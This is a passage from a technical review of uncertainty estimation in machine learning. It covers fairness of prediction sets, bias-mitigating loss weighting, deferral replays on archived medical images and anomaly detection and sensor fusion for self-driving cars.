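All three had a target of 90% coverage. The table compares the first two. The last column is the improvement in the group that gained most divided by the improvement in the group that gained least, both measured as changes in the odds of a right answer. A value of 1 means that every group gained equally.

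| Task and type of set | Largest coverage gap | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, standard | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, group-specific | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, standard | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, group-specific | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, standard | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices, group-specific | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

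Equalizing coverage across groups made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. To raise coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate, the method has to add answers to that group's sets, and larger sets help people less. In the photograph task, group-specific sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

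Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size instead, or the share of sets that contain a single answer. Set size seems to matter, but equal sizes don't guarantee equal benefit. In their own biography task, the average-size sets for women and men differed by only 0.01 answers, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with group-specific sets.

There is still a case for equal coverage. The volunteers could choose answers outside the set, and every mistake counted the same, but a doctor might treat a disease missing from the set as ruled out. A group with lower coverage would then have more missed diseases and would not get the stated 90% coverage. Making the sets equally long would not fix this, because groups with harder cases need longer sets to reach the same coverage. Equal coverage seems the better standard when people use sets to exclude diagnoses, and equal benefit when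 they use them as hints. In either case, a hospital should measure both the sets and the decisions people make with them.

### Using uncertainty to reduce bias during training

If images that contradict a shortcut have high epistemic uncertainty, a developer can give them more weight without knowing what the shortcut is. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, multiply the loss on each training image by

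weight = (1 + σ)^κ

Here σ measures how much the probability of the correct class varies between plausible versions of the network sampled during training, and κ sets how strongly σ affects an image's weight. With κ = 5, an image with σ = 0.2 counts about 2.5 times as much as one with σ = 0.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with an artificial shortcut. They turned 95% of the images grey in five classes and only 5% in the other five, so colour became a clue to the class. Images that went against this pattern made up 5% of the data but 20% of the tenth with the highest uncertainty scores, four times the rate expected by chance. Most of the images in that tenth still followed the pattern.

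The final test used a grey and a coloured version of the test images. The bias score is 0 if a model assigns equal numbers of grey and coloured images to each class. The opportunity gap is the average difference in detection rate between the two versions.

| Method | Told about colour? | Accuracy | Bias score | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 88.5% | 0.074 | 13.1 points |
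| Uncertainty-weighted loss | No | 89.2% | 0.035 | 12.1 points |
| Domain-independent training | Yes | 92.9% | 0.004 | 1.1 points |

Sampling plausible networks without the weights gave a bias score of 0.060, so much of the improvement came from the weights. But the opportunity gap shrank by only 7%, compared with 92% for domain-independent training, which uses colour information to learn separate class boundaries for grey and coloured images. A developer who knows the shortcut is better off using that knowledge, so uncertainty weights are mainly useful for shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

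Stone and colleagues also trained a face detector on celebrity photographs and tested it on a more diverse collection. The weighted loss reduced the gap in detection rates for every subgroup. The most uncertain training images included faces in unusual poses, in poor lighting or partly covered by objects, so the weights did not single out demographic groups. Setting κ too high made detection worse, probably because the network memorized the few images with large weights.

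A successor, *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023), uses the same link between uncertainty and images that contradict a shortcut, but adjusts the network's estimate of which parameters are plausible. It also notes that no single method worked on every dataset in comparisons across several with known biases.

All such methods need some training images that contradict the shortcut. If every patient with fluid in the training data had a chest tube, there would be no such images to weight. Choosing κ is also difficult when the bias is unknown. Stone and colleagues chose it by the loss on validation images split from the training data. If those images contain the same shortcut, a model that relies on it can still get a low loss, and the κ with the lowest loss may be too small to remove the bias.

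## Replays of deferral on archived patient cases

Most of the evidence for deferral in medicine comes from replays. Researchers run a model on archived cases with known diagnoses, set aside the cases it is least certain about as if referring them to a doctor, and score the model on the rest. This puts no patients at risk and takes up no doctor's time.

### Why accuracy on the answered cases rises

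The model's answers stay the same however many cases it defers, so its overall accuracy is fixed:

overall accuracy = answer rate × accuracy on answered cases + (1 − answer rate) × accuracy on deferred cases

On average, deferring cases at random does not change accuracy on the cases the model still answers. Deferring by a score that ranks errors even slightly below correct answers raises that accuracy and correspondingly lowers accuracy on the deferred cases. A rise in accuracy on the answered cases therefore shows only that the score ranks cases better than chance.

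To judge whether deferral would help patients, a hospital needs to know how accurate its doctors are on the cases the model would answer. Suppose a model is right on 85% of all scans and on 95% of those it answers. If radiologists are right on 98% of the scans the model answers, letting the model answer them adds errors.

### Early replays on diabetic eye disease

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They trained convolutional networks on 35,126 retinal photographs and tested them on 53,576 others. They used Monte Carlo dropout and deferred the photographs whose predicted probability varied most between runs. As a control, they deferred the same number at random.

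With 20% of the photographs deferred by uncertainty score, the network for detecting any retinopathy was correct on about 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% under random deferral. By the equation above, it was correct on about 75% of the deferred photographs. The uncertainty score therefore selected harder cases, but most of the deferred answers were correct.

Leibig and colleagues also measured the AUC for diagnosis, which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse retinopathy, it rose from 0.927 with no deferral to 0.947 with 20% of photographs deferred to a doctor and 0.956 with 30%. On a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 0.955 to 0.978 with 30% deferred. But another network, which combined information from both of a patient's eyes, reached 0.947 on the main test set without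 deferring anything, the same AUC as the first network with 20% deferred.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) turned this design into a public benchmark with two kinds of distribution shift. For the country shift, models train on photographs from the United States and are tested on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. For the severity shift, they train on eyes with at most moderate disease and are tested on 3,524 with severe or advanced disease. The benchmark scores the cases a model does not defer, at every deferral rate, on images like those used in training, on shifted images and on a mixture of both.

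The severity test shows why the make-up of the test set matters. Every shifted image comes from a patient with the disease, so accuracy on these images is the detection rate, and a model that called everyone ill would score 100%. False alarms can be measured only on the familiar images. Mixing familiar and shifted images is closer to a clinic's problem, because ranking the images by a good uncertainty score should then put the unfamiliar ones first in line for the doctor.

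### Comparing the model with the clinician

A model's uncertainty doesn't show whether a clinician would do better. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses archived cases to learn when to accept the model's answer and when to accept the clinician's. Each archived case must include the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

Suppose the model was right on 60% of archived scans at a confidence of 60%, and clinicians were right on 55% of them. At a confidence of 90%, the model was right on 88% and clinicians on 95%. Deferring scans below 80% confidence would give clinicians the scans on which they do worse than the model and leave the model the scans on which clinicians do better. A rule learned from both the model's and the clinicians' answers would instead defer the scans at 90% confidence and keep those at 60%. But this rule depends on the skill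 of those particular clinicians, so a hospital with different staff may need a different one.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands also used archived clinical decisions in a large mammography replay, published in *Radiology* in August 2025. The replay covered 41,469 screening exams of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening, and another 34 had appeared between screenings. The researchers divided the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on one and tested them on the other.

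The model gave each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score, the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty score was low, the model's answer alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, the replay used the archived decision of two radiologists.

| | Two radiologists read every exam | Model reads alone when certain |
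|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The test half had about 20,700 exams, so the difference in detection amounts to a few cancers at most. RSNA shows one cancer found at screening that the model would have missed with high confidence. It was an early cancer confined to the milk ducts in a 52-year-old woman, and the two radiologists had disagreed about it.

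Unlike many others, this replay compares the model with radiologists on the exams the model would read alone, and it reports how the cancers were distributed between those exams and the rest. On the exams the model would read alone, it detected 85.4% of the cancers and the radiologists detected 88.9%. There were 9.8 cancers per 1,000 exams on which the model was certain and 8.6 per 1,000 among the others, with overlapping confidence intervals. The radiologists still read about 59% of the cancers, but they also read 62% of the exams, so the model's good results did not come from sending them a disproportionate share of the cancers.

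The benefits may differ between groups and countries. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so two radiologists would still read a larger share of their exams. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably don't apply directly to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam. The comparison there would be with a single reader, and the best thresholds could change.

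### Where the disease ends up

Accuracy on the answered cases can rise mainly because the model recognizes healthy patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognize abnormal images from cameras inside the digestive tract. They trained the networks on 837 images of one resolution and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions to simulate a change of equipment. They averaged the networks' predictions to get the answer and used the entropy of that average to decide which cases to defer.

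| | All images | Most certain 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.683 | 0.852 |
| Specificity (share of normal images called normal) | 0.845 | 0.985 |
| Sensitivity (share of abnormal images called abnormal) | 0.461 | 0.611 |

The paper also reports a sensitivity of 0.417 and a specificity of 0.874 on all images. By either sensitivity figure, the model misses more than half of the abnormal images when it classifies every case, and nearly four in ten when it classifies only the cases with the lowest uncertainty.

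Based on the published rates, about 525 of the 1,477 images the model answered were abnormal, and it missed about 205 of them. It raised only about 14 false alarms. About 18% of its roughly 1,140 "normal" answers were therefore wrong. These figures don't support leaving cases unread when the model confidently calls them normal, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that it sorts such cases reliably.

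This error rate would be lower in most screening programmes, where far fewer images are abnormal than the 42% in this test. If 5% were abnormal and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 2% of the "normal" answers would be wrong. The model would still miss 39% of the abnormal images that it did not defer.

The model deferred about 1,950 abnormal images, or 79% of all the abnormal ones. It deferred 75% of images overall, so disease was only slightly more common among the deferred images than in the full set. Deferred patients with disease still reach a doctor, so the greater danger is disease that the model misses in the cases it answers, because nobody rechecks them.

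In the skin-cancer replay of Khan and Ahmad, deferring the most uncertain 10% of images raised accuracy, averaged over eight diagnoses, from 89.7% to 93.2%. Deferring 20% raised it to 95.1%. Among the answered images, the model missed a smaller share of all three types of cancer, not only of melanomas:

| Cancer | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 13.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
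| Basal cell carcinoma | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 14.3% | 10.6% | 7.9% |

These rates don't show how many cancers the model deferred. The model must have deferred at least 5 of every 100 melanomas for the rate to fall from 13.8% to 9.2%. About 8 confident misses would remain if it deferred 15, and between 5 and 6 if it deferred 40, but deferring 40 would leave dermatologists with far more melanomas to diagnose. A hospital would need the number of deferred cancers to plan for the remaining misses and the added diagnoses.

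A model's uncertainty isn't always much higher for high-risk cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 170 cysts with known tissue diagnoses. It classified 87 of 107 low-risk cysts correctly but only 27 of 63 high-risk ones. Yet its average uncertainty was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.73 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

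Aktas and colleagues suggest that doctors could rely on the model for cysts with a low-risk prediction and low uncertainty. Without deferral, 36 of the 123 cysts classified as low-risk (29%) were actually high-risk, so the proposal is safe only if the uncertainty score flags nearly all of those 36. Average uncertainty was 0.72 for correct predictions and 0.78 for wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the score can identify wrong predictions that reliably.

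### When deferral removes the small tumours

Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained models to outline liver tumours on CT scans and examined which cases the models deferred. They used 103 patients for training and tested the models on two outside collections, the larger with 118 patients. They scored each outline with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour divided by the sum of their sizes, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect outline.

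On the larger collection, the convolutional model had an average Dice score of 0.366. When it deferred the 30% of scans with the lowest confidence, its average on the rest rose to 0.516, and the share of complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2%. When it deferred half the scans, the average was 0.627 and no complete failures remained.

Part of this improvement required no uncertainty estimate. Removing only the 22 scans on which the model had marked no tumour raised the average to 0.450. Ranking the other scans by confidence brought further improvement only below an answer rate of about 80%. Measured by the average error over answer rates from 30% to 100%, ranking by confidence achieved about 90% of the improvement over random deferral that a perfect ranking would have brought.

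Every patient in this test had a tumour, so a blank result, meaning a scan with no tumour marked, was always a failure. In a hospital where most patients have healthy livers, a blank result is usually right. A rule that defers every blank result would send nearly all those healthy patients to a radiologist, and the gain from deferring the 22 blank results in this test can't be assumed to apply there.

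The tumours on the deferred scans were mostly small, with a median volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL on the answered scans. Based on the published percentages, the model deferred about 23 of the 37 patients with less than 5 mL of tumour and about 12 of the 81 others. The training data explain much of this, since only 1.9% of the training patients had so little tumour, compared with 31.4% of the test patients.

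This deferral is useful for a patient with a small tumour, because the average Dice score on the deferred scans was only 0.01. But it leaves the radiologist with the tumours that are hardest to detect and automates the large ones that are easiest to see. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that deferral doesn't solve the small-tumour problem. The average score is higher on the answered scans mainly because those patients are easier cases.

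Deferral worked much less well for the transformer. On scans where it missed the tumour completely, its highest predicted probability averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the other two models. Even with half the scans deferred, its average Dice score was 0.392. This agrees with the benchmarks, where transformers were less well calibrated on medical images, but this transformer was also trained differently, and more training might have changed its behaviour.

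### Abstaining on single findings in chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show several findings, and a model may be sure about one and unsure about another. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a paper in *Scientific Reports* on a model that abstains separately on each finding. When the model made 70% of its predictions on the NIH collection of X-rays and withheld the rest, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four findings. Yesil describes this as cutting errors by up to a third.

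The paper's earlier versions give a less uniform picture. A page for the revised manuscript, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), reports gains of 0.04 to 0.09 under the same conditions. The preprint, by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, used the AUC for diagnosis instead of balanced accuracy. On the NIH images, the AUC fell for three of the four findings:

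| Finding | Predictions deferred | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 25.2% | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 45.7% | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 29.4% | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 43.0% | 0.733 | 0.680 |

Aperstein and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the NIH images and the others. It can also happen without any distribution shift. Suppose 10 patients have a finding and 100 don't, and the model gives them these probabilities:

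| Predicted probability | Patients with the finding | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0 |
| 45% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 90 |

For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.81 and be right on 93% of patients when it reports a finding only at predicted probabilities above 50%. If it defers every patient with a predicted probability of 45%, its accuracy on the remaining patients rises to 97%, but its AUC falls to 0.70. The AUC falls because the model has deferred half of the patients with the finding and confidently missed most of the other half. Since accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions, a paper should report both, along with the number of deferred and retained patients who have the finding.

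The preprint's main result also contains an averaging error. It reports that deferral by entropy raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.83, but the four values it lists for entropy (0.79, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.77) average 0.80. By that calculation, the average AUC barely rose. The AUC for consolidation fell from 0.87 to 0.77.

The effect on workload depends on how much the deferrals overlap. If a model defers 30% of predictions for each of four findings, a radiologist has to look at every X-ray with at least one deferred finding. That would be 30% of the X-rays if the model always deferred all four findings together, but 76% if it deferred them independently (1 − 0.7⁴), so the radiologist could skip only 24% of the X-rays even though the model answered 70% of the predictions. The preprint used a different rule, which accepts an X-ray if the model is confident about at least one finding. This defers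 fewer X-rays but can leave a doubtful finding unread.

### Choosing a threshold and taking it elsewhere

Instead of fixing the share of deferred cases, a hospital could start from the risk it is willing to accept. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, propose this for tumour outlines in radiotherapy:

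1. Define an acceptable outline, for example one with a Dice score of at least 0.7.
2. Set a limit on the share of scans on which the system may accept a poor outline without review.
3. Choose the certainty threshold that automates the most good outlines within that limit.
4. Resample the test cases many times to estimate how small the automated share might be.

In one example with a 5% limit on poor outlines, the system could automate good outlines for at least 27% of scans, with 95% confidence. Rimez and colleagues say that fewer than 5% of the automated outlines would then be poor, but their formula measures poor outlines as a share of all scans. If the system accepts good outlines for 27% of scans and poor ones for 5%, then 5/32 of the accepted outlines, or about 16%, are poor. A hospital should decide which of the two percentages to limit.

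The method exposes weak systems that summary scores can hide. When the limit on poor automated outlines was 3%, most systems for outlining pancreatic tumours could not guarantee that the share of good ones would exceed 3%.

The choice of threshold also has to account for the correct results it will flag. Borden, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of U-Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, looked for organ outlines that a model had drawn on CT slices where the reference had none. They set the threshold to flag a tenth of the correct outlines. For the heart, it caught 136 of 237 false outlines and flagged 94 of 944 correct ones. For the left lung, it caught 324 of 448 false outlines and flagged 130 of 1,296 correct ones. A person checking every flagged outline would spend some time on correct ones, but if software deleted them, treatment planning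 could proceed without an outline of the heart.

A threshold that works on one hospital's archive may perform differently at another. In the endoscopy study, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues also randomly divided the images into training and test sets, so both had the same mix of resolutions. The most certain 25% of answers were then all correct, compared with 85.2% when the resolutions differed. The model in the latter case was trained on far fewer images, so the change in resolution explains only part of the drop.

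Recalibrating the model on the new images with temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.172 to about 0.039 but left the AUC for diagnosis at 0.72. It also kept the cases in the same order, so a model that answers a fixed 25% of them would still make the same errors.

Kutlu and colleagues tested whether confidence thresholds transfer between datasets by choosing them on their smaller collection, which had 15 patients, and applying them to the larger one. For the transformer, a threshold meant to keep 70% of the scans kept only 40.7%, which would have nearly doubled the radiologists' share of the work. For the other two models, thresholds meant to keep 70% or 50% kept 8 to 13 percentage points more than planned. Kutlu and colleagues consider this a good result, and the Dice scores on the answered scans did improve, but more scans than intended would also go without review. Some of these differences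 could be due to chance, because the thresholds were chosen on so few patients.

### What happens after deferral

Many replays score only the cases the model answers, which leaves out the doctor's decisions on the deferred cases. The mammography replay did better by using the radiologists' archived decisions. However, those radiologists read every exam and did not know which ones a model would find uncertain. If they read only the uncertain exams, they might take more care, recall more women or tire sooner.

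The deferred cases may also be hard for doctors. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom said that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams with high model uncertainty. A hospital that assumes its doctors will be as accurate on deferred cases as they usually are would then overestimate their accuracy.

Harder exams may also take longer to read. If an uncertain exam takes 20% longer than a certain one, removing 38% of the exams saves about 34% of the reading time. The archive contains no reading times for the new arrangement, and Verboom calls for a prospective trial to measure them. Trials such as MASAI, which tested AI in Swedish breast screening, can show how radiologists behave when a model changes their work.

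Archived diagnoses also depend on what doctors did at the time. Suppose both radiologists sent home a woman with a slow-growing tumour, and nobody found it while the records were being kept. If the model recalls her, the replay counts a false alarm, although a biopsy might have confirmed cancer. If the model also misses the tumour, the replay counts a correct "normal" answer. In the mammography replay, the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, and the archive can't show what further tests would have found in women whom the radiologists had not recalled.

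## Driving tests on recorded data and in simulation

In the medical replays, a deferred scan could wait for a doctor. A moving car has no expert available to review doubtful frames, and at 50 km/h it travels 1.4 metres between frames if its sensors record ten a second. The system has to respond to its own uncertainty by slowing down, keeping a greater distance, relying on another sensor or, in some designs, consulting a larger model over a wireless link.

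Braking is also risky, and the risk depends on the traffic. Suppose hitting an obstacle causes a loss of 1,000. If braking on an empty street causes a loss of 10, the car should brake under Chow's rule whenever the estimated probability that the road is clear is below 99%. With a lorry close behind, the loss from braking might be 200, which lowers the threshold to 80%. Because traffic changes quickly, a car may need a new threshold every few seconds, whereas a hospital can keep the same one for months.

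Many driving systems work in stages. Perception detects objects, fusion combines the sensor data, motion prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a route. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can grow from stage to stage and that information can be lost between them. An uncertainty estimate limits this loss only if the next stage uses it. Suppose a detector gives a 40% probability that a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian there would step into the road 70% of the time. The planner should allow for a 28% chance of someone in the car's path. If the detector reports only objects with a probability above 50%, the planner gets no information about this possible pedestrian.

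### Unknown objects in camera and laser data

Anomaly benchmarks test whether a perception system notices objects that its training labels don't cover, such as a chair on the road. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are two established benchmarks for camera images. For laser scans, the Spotting the Unexpected benchmark (STU) has 72 driving sequences. Some of its hazards occurred naturally, and others are buckets, chairs or surfboards that people placed there on purpose. A laser scanner produces a cloud of points, and the system has to give each point an anomaly score. Researchers mainly report three measures:

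- AUC, here for ranking unknown points above familiar ones
- the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which is the share of familiar points flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unknown ones
- average precision, the share of flagged points that really are unknown, averaged over all detection rates

The first two measures don't depend on how rare unknown objects are, but the share of flags that are false does. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, of which 100 lie on an unknown object. At an FPR95 of 3.3%, the system flags 95 of those 100 points and about 3,300 familiar ones, so only 3% of its flags are correct. Precision can be much higher at a lower detection rate, and average precision takes this into account.

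*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the long tail in laser data. Most points come from roads and buildings and very few from bicycles, so a fixed anomaly score tends to work for common classes and fail on rare ones. The paper's network learns a typical pattern of outputs for each class. An attention step compares each new point's class scores with these patterns, then multiplies the point's anomaly score by a weight of at least 1.

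Training the network also requires examples of unknown objects. Li and colleagues create some by raising patches of road in existing scans into smooth random bumps. They also use points outside the dataset's normal classes, but give these a softer training target because many belong to ordinary things such as rubbish bins and lamps.

The table shows results on the STU test set for networks with the same architecture. In the last column, an object counts as found only if the flagged region matches it closely enough.

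| Method | AUC | FPR95 | Average precision | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.867 | 58.1% | 5.2% | 16.8% |
| Highest class score | 0.845 | 81.5% | 1.0% | 26.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.993 | 3.3% | 61.3% | 25.6% |

The new method found about a quarter of the objects, no more than the simple score in the second row, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Judging from the published object-level scores, about 40% of the objects it reported were real anomalies, compared with about 1% for the simple score. A car might still slow down for a missed object if some of its points were flagged, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

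Most of the improvement came from the artificial bumps. On the validation data, average precision was 2% when the network trained only on the leftover points, 59% with the bumps and a fixed anomaly score, and 74% with the learned weights as well. In a comparison that used a simpler energy score, a correction based on the number of points in each class lowered average precision from 57% to 24%, while the learned weights raised it to 67%. Bumps that rise from the road resemble the objects in this benchmark, so the method may do less well on hazards with other shapes, such as a hanging cable.

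Rankings can also change with the detection rate. In the camera test described earlier, the ensemble clearly beat the single-run score of Zhang and colleagues at 98% detection but not at 95%. A plausible reason is that the energy part of the single-run score takes extreme values for some difficult familiar pixels, while averaging several networks smooths them out.

### Rare classes and unknown objects in 3D scenes

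A 3D occupancy model divides the space around a car into small cubes (voxels). It predicts from camera images which voxels are occupied and by what, including voxels hidden from view. In SemanticKITTI, a standard street dataset, the rare classes together make up about 2% of the voxels. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that has learned its rare classes poorly will also be poor at detecting unknown objects, because it tends to label them as a rare class. In one of their examples, an earlier model labels a piece of clothing as a cyclist.

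ProOOD keeps a prototype for each class, a running average of the internal features of that class's voxels. It fills in hidden voxels with features from the prototypes they most resemble, and it strengthens the features of voxels that look like a rare class. To score anomalies, it compares each voxel's features with the prototype of its predicted class and with the average for that class in the current scene. It also compares the voxel's class scores with the scene average. The anomaly score is the largest of the three mismatches, so one large mismatch is enough to give a voxel a high score.

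ProOOD had a small effect on rare classes in absolute terms. Researchers score occupancy predictions by dividing the overlap between predicted and true volumes by their combined volume. When Zhang and colleagues added ProOOD to SGN, an existing network, the average score for rare classes rose from 3.48% to 4.35%. This is a gain of 0.87 percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of 24.8%. The score for pedestrians rose from 1.1% to 2.1%, while the score for cyclists fell from 2.5% to 2.0%. With a stronger network, VoxDet, the average for rare classes rose only from 6.17% to 6.34%.

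The results for unknown objects varied with the data. The table compares ordinary SGN, which uses an earlier anomaly score, with SGN plus ProOOD. Average precision here counts a flag as correct if it is within 0.8 metres of an anomaly.

| Test data | Precision, SGN | Precision, with ProOOD | AUC, SGN | AUC, with ProOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI, artificial anomalies | 8.2% | 27.9% | 0.605 | 0.643 |
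| VAA-KITTI-360, artificial anomalies | 13.3% | 14.6% | 0.473 | 0.469 |
| VAA-STU, recorded anomalies | 2.9% | 8.0% | 0.645 | 0.621 |

Precision more than tripled on the first dataset but hardly changed on the second. The AUC on the second was below 0.5, which means that anomalous voxels tended to score lower than familiar ones. On the recorded anomalies, precision improved but the AUC fell.

The main results don't include a false-positive rate, but the AUC sets a minimum for it. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of x has an AUC of at least 0.95 × (1 − x). With an AUC of 0.643, a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous voxels would therefore also flag at least 32% of the familiar ones.

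With the earlier anomaly score, ProOOD's network had a precision of 14.5% on VAA-KITTI, compared with 8.2% for ordinary SGN. Better features therefore helped even without the new score, which raised precision further to 27.9%. The improvement from the features could support the proposed link between rare classes and unknown objects, but it may not come from the rare classes, because ProOOD also changes how the network fills in hidden areas.

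### From error rates to false alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that seems low on a benchmark can be too high for driving. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about 36 false alarms an hour. If a real unknown hazard appears once in 100 hours and the detector always catches it, there are 3,600 false alarms for every true one. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 hours would require a rate of about one in 3.6 million frames.

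A developer could require three flagged frames in a row before the car reacts. If errors in different frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in 28,000 hours. But a reflection that causes a false flag in one frame is usually still there in the next. The 36 flagged frames might come from four reflections that last nine frames each, and the car would react to all four. The rule also delays every genuine warning by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

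The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Thirty-six emergency stops an hour would be dangerous, but a car could shift to relying somewhat less on its camera and more on its laser scanner 36 times an hour without the passengers noticing.

### Degraded images and sensor fusion

A self-driving car can rely less on a bad camera image only if the system detects that the image is bad, and the object detector's uncertainty scores often don't show this. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested how well various scores separate clean photographs from copies with blur, noise and other corruption. At the mildest of five corruption levels, the detectors' uncertainty scores had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55, close to chance. Even at the strongest level, the best reached only 0.78. These scores depend on the objects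 a detector finds, so when it finds none, the road may be clear or the image may be too corrupted for it to detect anything.

Becker and colleagues trained a separate monitor that responds to an image's quality instead of its content. Training pulls together the features of different images that have the same mixture of blur, noise and compression, and pushes apart the features of images with different mixtures. The monitor then measures how much the direction of an image's features differs from the average direction for clean images. With one of the detectors they tried, the monitor's AUC was 0.89 at the mildest level of degradation and 0.97 at the strongest.

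The monitor did worse in real weather. For heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog, its AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, or from 0.72 to 0.97 when training included artificial weather. The monitor also doesn't predict whether the detector will make a mistake, and a new camera may need a new threshold.

A fusion system can use this kind of information separately for each sensor and each part of the scene. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, do so in five steps:

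1. Convert the camera, laser and radar features to a shared map of the scene, usually as seen from above.
2. At each location, measure how far each sensor's features are from the nearest of a set of stored training examples. A large distance may mean a faulty sensor or just an unfamiliar scene.
3. Have a vision-language model refine this uncertainty map by taking the whole scene into account.
4. Multiply the features at each location by 1 minus their uncertainty.
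5. Give each sensor an overall weight that falls as its uncertainty rises.

The overall weights only partly suppress a failed sensor. With the published settings, each sensor's weight is proportional to exp(−u) + v/2, where u is the sensor's uncertainty from 0 to 1 and v is the variance of u across the sensors. If the camera has failed (u = 1) and the laser and radar are perfect (u = 0), the camera still gets 18% of the weight. Without the variance term it would get 16%, because adding the same amount to every sensor makes the shares more equal. Suppressing a failed camera therefore depends mostly on step 4.

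On aiMotive, a dataset for detecting objects in 3D, CRUISE reached an average precision of 68.37%, compared with 65.85% for the same base model without uncertainty estimates. The gain was 3.0 points in rain and 0.6 on highways, which fits the idea that uncertainty matters most when sensors are unreliable. However, two other fusion systems without uncertainty estimates did slightly better than CRUISE in rain. On the test set of DeLiVER, where the model labels every pixel, the average overlap with the correct labels rose from 49.32% to 52.63%.

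Uncertainty accounts for only part of the gain, since CRUISE also adds new attention modules to the base model. In a test with simulated faults, these modules alone raised average precision from 61.32% to 64.25%, and adding the sensor weights raised it to 68.85%. The full system scored 73.42% in the same test on ordinary data, which is hard to reconcile with the 68.37% in the main comparison, so the size of each contribution is unclear.

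Wang and colleagues also compared CRUISE with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on blurred or poorly exposed images and noisy laser scans. CRUISE averaged 65.89%, and the best alternative averaged 63.98%. Without the vision-language model, CRUISE scored 63.56%, so its advantage depended on that model.

CRUISE took 0.64 to 0.70 seconds per frame on one graphics card, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 9 to 10 metres. Wang and colleagues suggest that faster hardware could shorten this time. They simulated the sensor faults and measured only perception, so the results don't show that a car using CRUISE would drive more safely.

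### From predicted motion to a route

A car that has correctly detected a cyclist still has to predict where the cyclist will go. Many prediction systems produce several possible paths, each with a probability, because an average path can be misleading. If a cyclist at a T-junction is equally likely to turn left or right, the average path leads straight into the wall opposite. The planner has to leave room for both turns. Some of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since the cyclist may not have decided yet.

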